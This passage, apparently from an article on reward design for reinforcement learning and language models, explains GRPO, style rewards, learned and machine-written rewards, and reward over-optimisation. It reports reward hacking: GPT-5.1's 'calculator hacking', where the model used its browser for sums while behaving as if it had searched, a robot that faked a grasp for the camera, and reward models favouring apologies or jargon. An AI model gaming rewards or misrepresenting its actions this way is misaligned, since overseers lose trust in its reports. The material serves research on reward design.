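On easy questions, however, GRPO can make that choice almost irrelevant. Suppose a model answers the same question eight times, always correctly, with four answers of 2,000 tokens and four of 6,000. The rewards are 0.95 and 0.85, with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Right and wrong answers would get the same advantages in a group split evenly between them. Cutting the weight from 0.2 to 0.02 wouldn't change these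 values. Leaving out the division, as Verma did for the search agent, would shrink them.

Answers can also grow longer without any reward for length. Some versions of GRPO divide each answer's update by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then receives −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Verma found that this division was weakening the penalty on long wrong answers. Correcting the formula removes this cause of longer answers, while a length penalty would only counteract it.

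### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek's R1-Zero model often mixed languages in its reasoning. When DeepSeek trained the later DeepSeek-R1, it added a readability reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If the target is English and 900 of 1,000 words are in English, the reward is 0.9.

The developers reported that this slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. The arithmetic shows how such a trade can arise. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the model can choose between two ways of reasoning:

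| Way of reasoning | Accuracy | Share in the target language | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes languages freely | 65% | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| Keeps mostly to one language | 62% | 0.98 | 1.60 |

Training on the sum favours the second way, even though it is less accurate. This reward has to stay in place until training ends, like the penalties on a walking robot's gait and unlike the tool reward.

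### A taste for goblins

R1's developers knew what they were giving up, but a reward for style can also have effects nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained why the company's models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including a "Nerdy" one with instructions to use playful language. During training, OpenAI rewarded the model for fitting that personality, and the reward turned out to favour creature metaphors.

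After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The pattern became much clearer with GPT-5.4, when Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The playful instructions could explain some of that difference, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had written for the same task during training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Because the outputs were for the same task, this result doesn't merely reflect subjects in which goblins naturally come up. The percentage doesn't show how much higher those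 outputs scored.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in responses with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. The same network produces both kinds of response, so a habit it learns in one setting can carry over to the other.

The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for further training, which can strengthen a habit that a reward first produced. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. The model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

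OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. Because the company changed both the reward and the data, its account doesn't show how much each contributed to the spread.

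Other developers could use the same comparison before training, by taking pairs of answers to the same question and checking whether the reward favours an irrelevant feature. But they would need to know which feature to look for. OpenAI knew to look for goblins because users and employees had already noticed them.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as a form of reward hacking, but they don't identify the reward responsible. A reward for using the browser that didn't check what the model used it for would encourage this behaviour, since a simple sum would be rewarded as much as a real search.

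OpenAI treats calculator hacking as a form of misalignment, so it was an unintended result of training. The tool reward in the mathematics experiments was deliberate shaping, added because its designers wanted more tool calls.

Williams and colleagues predict how often a new model will misbehave by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user message, and having the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. Their retrospective tests indicate that this method would have exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release.

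It did much worse at predicting how common the habit would be in GPT-5.4:

| Model and measurement | Cases per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in real use | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in real use | 35.2 |

The team forecast that the rate would fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled, to about one turn in 2,800. This was the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT environment. They suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with a different version of the software from the one that served users, which they have since fixed. Habits that involve tools are especially hard to forecast this way, because the simulation has to reproduce how the tools respond as well as what the user wrote.

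## Can learned or machine-written rewards replace hand-built ones?

More than half of the designers in the hungry-agent study submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour. Designers can instead have a program learn the reward from people's judgements, or have a language model write the reward code and revise it based on the results. Both methods work well on some tasks, but both depend on information from the designer, which can also be wrong.

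### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often tell which of two attempts is better without being able to put the reason into code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to give each step a reward, so that the preferred clips had higher totals. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted choice is

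P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

With totals of 2 and 1, the network predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. Training reduces the loss

−log(probability the network gave to the person's choice)

which is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, which limits the influence of a careless click. The agent trains on the network's reward while people go on comparing new clips of its behaviour.

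Comparisons can't fully determine a reward. Adding the same constant to every step's reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference doesn't change. But the constant can change the best policy when an agent can end the episode early, as the wolf did by running into a rock. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero and removed variable-length episodes. They said they removed these episodes because the way an episode ends can reveal the task.

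The best-known test was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives as code. In words, it is

backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot trained on this formula did flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than that of the robot trained on human comparisons. The second robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The formula has no term for a clean landing, but a person watching a clip notices a bad one immediately. This evidence is only anecdotal, because the researchers supplied the judgements for this task themselves and didn't measure elegance.

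People's choices can also act as shaping. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent made progress toward overtaking, and an agent trained on those preferences outperformed one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

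The network also needs the right information. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 comparisons to train Hopper to do two flips per jump. A reward model given only the current state failed because it couldn't count the rotations.

### What can go wrong with learned rewards

With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to turn a goal into a formula, but the reward depends on what people can see. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

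The learned reward is also unreliable for behaviour that nobody has compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly.

Even a reward model that is mostly right can mislead an agent that optimises it hard enough. The following numbers adapt an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A language model can give answer A, B or C, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature that only C has. Training changes the probability of each answer to

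new probability ∝ old probability × exp(learned reward / λ)

where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

| Training | A | B | C | Average learned reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training mostly moves the model from B to A, which is an improvement. Strong training moves it to C, the worst answer, but the learned reward keeps rising, so a designer who watched only that reward would think the model was still improving.

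Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2023. The learned reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, much as OpenAI's style reward favoured creature words.

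Quality doesn't always improve before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on 320 held-out examples was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

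An imperfect reward needn't cause a decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward that is wrong by the same constant for every answer still ranks them correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour answers that training can make more common. New comparisons can correct some of these errors, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model only slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

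### Eureka's search for reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. Their search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains an agent on each function that runs.
3. A separate fitness function, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, scores the trained agents and so identifies the best reward.
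4. GPT-4 receives the code of that reward and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidate rewards (80 per search). When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the record of separate terms, performance on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6% on average. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 did better than 32 first attempts.

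Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, it matched or beat the expert-written rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. Those 24 tasks make up 83% of the total, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins.

Eureka had an advantage in this comparison because it could select from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that later scored the result, while each human reward was a single finished design. The human rewards had a different advantage, since the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. The result shows that a large automated search can beat an expert's reward, but not which would do better with an equal number of training runs.

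Starting Eureka's search from a human reward worked better than using either the human reward or Eureka alone on the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried it. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

Text2Reward, another system from the same period, writes reward code from a compact description of the environment and revises the code after human feedback. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks.

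Later work has mainly tried to reduce the number of training runs and give the language model better feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, which uses recorded behaviour to revise reward code without a new training run for every revision. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidate rewards as a tree, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of rewards. Eureka's feedback consists only of numbers, so *RDA* (2026) adds a visual analysis of what the agent did. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks so the language model can write a simpler reward for each.

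### Debugging a machine-written reward

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why rewards written by language models go wrong. They mainly used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Two kinds of failure recurred. In "reward flooding", a small reward at every step outweighs the reward for finishing. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In the second kind, the language model misunderstood the environment, for instance by using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the shaping reward was too small to guide the agent.

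To repair a reward, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on it for 500 episodes and applied simple rules. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program warned of reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate below 10%, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The language model then received its code, the results and any warnings, and wrote a new version. After up to three such rounds, a fresh agent trained for 3,000 episodes on the final reward. These are average success rates over ten runs:

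| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After repair | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, the best choice was to add no shaping at all. The large gains elsewhere also overstate the value of the diagnosis, because the repair prompt included a list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which both conditions had the same instructions and started from the same reward:

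| Language model | Task | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of these six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a simpler method, Haiku wrote two rewards and, after a short test of each, wrote two revisions of the better one without any diagnostic warnings. With the same amount of training, this method had average success rates of 98.4% and 61.7% on the two tasks, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic repair. Those differences weren't significant either, so the evidence supports testing and revising rewards more clearly than it supports the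 warnings.

The warnings could do harm on tasks with no yes-or-no measure of success, such as the simulated running robots that Wang and colleagues also tried. The program recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of about 2,000, so it warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful terms from the reward. On one of these tasks, the agent with the "repaired" reward scored 525, compared with 882 for an agent with the same total training and no added shaping.

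### Asking the language model only for a potential

A language model could estimate how close a state is to success and leave the task reward alone. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a language model that breaks a task into subgoals and scores progress toward the current one from 0 to 1. The score, times a constant, becomes a potential Φ(s, g) for state s and subgoal g, and the shaping reward is

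F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

They argue that the best policy stays the same however bad the scores are. For a fixed subgoal in a task that never ends, this follows from the 1999 theorem. They also checked it in a three-state example, where potentials up to 20 times as large as the task reward left the best policy unchanged.

As written, however, the terms don't cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent raises its score for "get the key" from 0.1 to 1, earning 0.9. The subgoal then becomes "open the door", for which the same state scores 0.3. The next shaping reward subtracts 0.3 instead of 1, so the agent keeps an extra 0.7. If its actions can affect when the subgoal changes, this can alter the best policy. The repair is to use the new subgoal in the first term:

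F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The terms then cancel even when the potential changes. The potential must still be zero when an episode ends, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes for potentials learned from images. A language model may also score the same state differently when asked twice, so the program should store the score given when the agent arrived, as with any changing potential.

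Hounwanou and colleagues haven't shown that their potential speeds up learning. In their only reinforcement learning trial, they switched the shaping off because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The trial therefore tested only the language model's plans. The agent with plans succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent, though the difference is uncertain with only three runs each. The plans contained instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall", which the progress-tracking program didn't recognise, so every agent stayed on its first subgoal.

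The argument for a similar claim about language models has a larger gap. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) adds a learned shaping term to a learned reward and claims that this preserves the best policy. With γ = 1, the term adds up to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. Because the finished response's potential depends on what the model writes, it can change which response is best, as the misleading final potential does in Grześ's example. The shaping term is also trained to be only approximately potential-based.

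With the same learning algorithm, the shaping did raise the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, from 84.3% to 90.8%. But the shaping was trained to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, so the gain may come from changing which responses score best, even though the claimed guarantee is that shaping leaves this unchanged.

### Measuring what a reward favours

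A designer can also leave the reward code unrestricted and measure its incentives before training on it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) does this for Overcooked, a game in which two chefs prepare soup together. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, so one must pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20, but the game's built-in shaping gives 5 for collecting any cooked soup.

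Their program takes a recorded moment from a game and replays one step twice, once with a chef acting, for example by collecting a soup, and once with the chef standing still. Comparing the two rewards shows whether the reward function favours the action. The designers specify in advance which actions should earn more than standing still, such as starting a complete recipe, and which shouldn't, such as collecting a worthless soup.

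For the built-in shaping, collecting a worthless soup came out ahead by 5. Agents trained on that reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test games, and every one was worthless. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol used the measurements to revise the reward:

| Reward | Advantage of collecting a worthless soup | Task score in development |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for worthless soups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
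| Shared reward for placing ingredients | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Also rewards the supplier when the cook collects a valid soup | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Removing the bad incentive stopped the chefs from making worthless soups but didn't teach them to make good ones. They began to cooperate when the chef who supplied the ingredients also received a share of the reward. To test this, Urgun and Gungor gave the cook all 6 points for each useful placement, instead of 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. The team's total shaping reward was unchanged, but its task score fell by 67.7, to 0.4, because the supplier almost stopped passing ingredients.

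They then retrained agents from scratch on the selected rewards, five times each. The other two tasks were a kitchen where each chef has a full set of equipment, and a game in which two agents must collect food together:

| Reward | Divided kitchen | Separate kitchens | Food collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
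| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| The same, with incentive measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The measured rewards had the highest average on every task, but the evidence for the measurements is weaker than those averages suggest. Each method ran only one search per task, so some of the difference could be luck. In the divided kitchen, the 95% interval for the gain over the hand-written reward ran from −8.8 to 50.3, which includes zero. With twice as much training, the lead over the Eureka-style reward shrank to 4.9 points (168.0 against 163.1). In the separate kitchens, the language model found most of the same repairs without the measurements. Unlike potential-based shaping, this method has no proof that the final reward preserves the best policy.

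### What the designer still has to supply

When a program can reliably test for success, machine search can do much of the work of tuning a shaping reward, but the designer still has to write the test. Eureka keeps whichever reward scores best on its fitness function, so if that function has a flaw, trying 400 candidates makes it more likely that one will exploit it. Eureka also used the same learning algorithm to choose its rewards and to evaluate them, so its results don't rule out the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in human designs.

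People still do some of the design work when they write the prompt. Haiku's first attempts at the larger DoorKey task succeeded 58.3% of the time with the basic prompt and 79.2% of the time with one that described the environment more fully and listed common mistakes. Someone had to know which details and mistakes to include. In Overcooked, the designers had to decide which actions the reward should favour before the language model could repair it.

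A fitness function can also miss what people want. Ma and colleagues had a person write comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, and GPT-4 used them to revise the reward. The resulting agent ran a little slower than the one from Eureka's automatic search, but its gait was safer and more stable. Most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower one.

When only people can judge whether a goal has been met, learning the reward replaces the problem of writing it by hand with the problem of collecting good labels. The designer has to decide whom to ask and what to show them, and keep collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes. A high score from the reward model doesn't prove that the agent does what people want, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system against separate human judgements.
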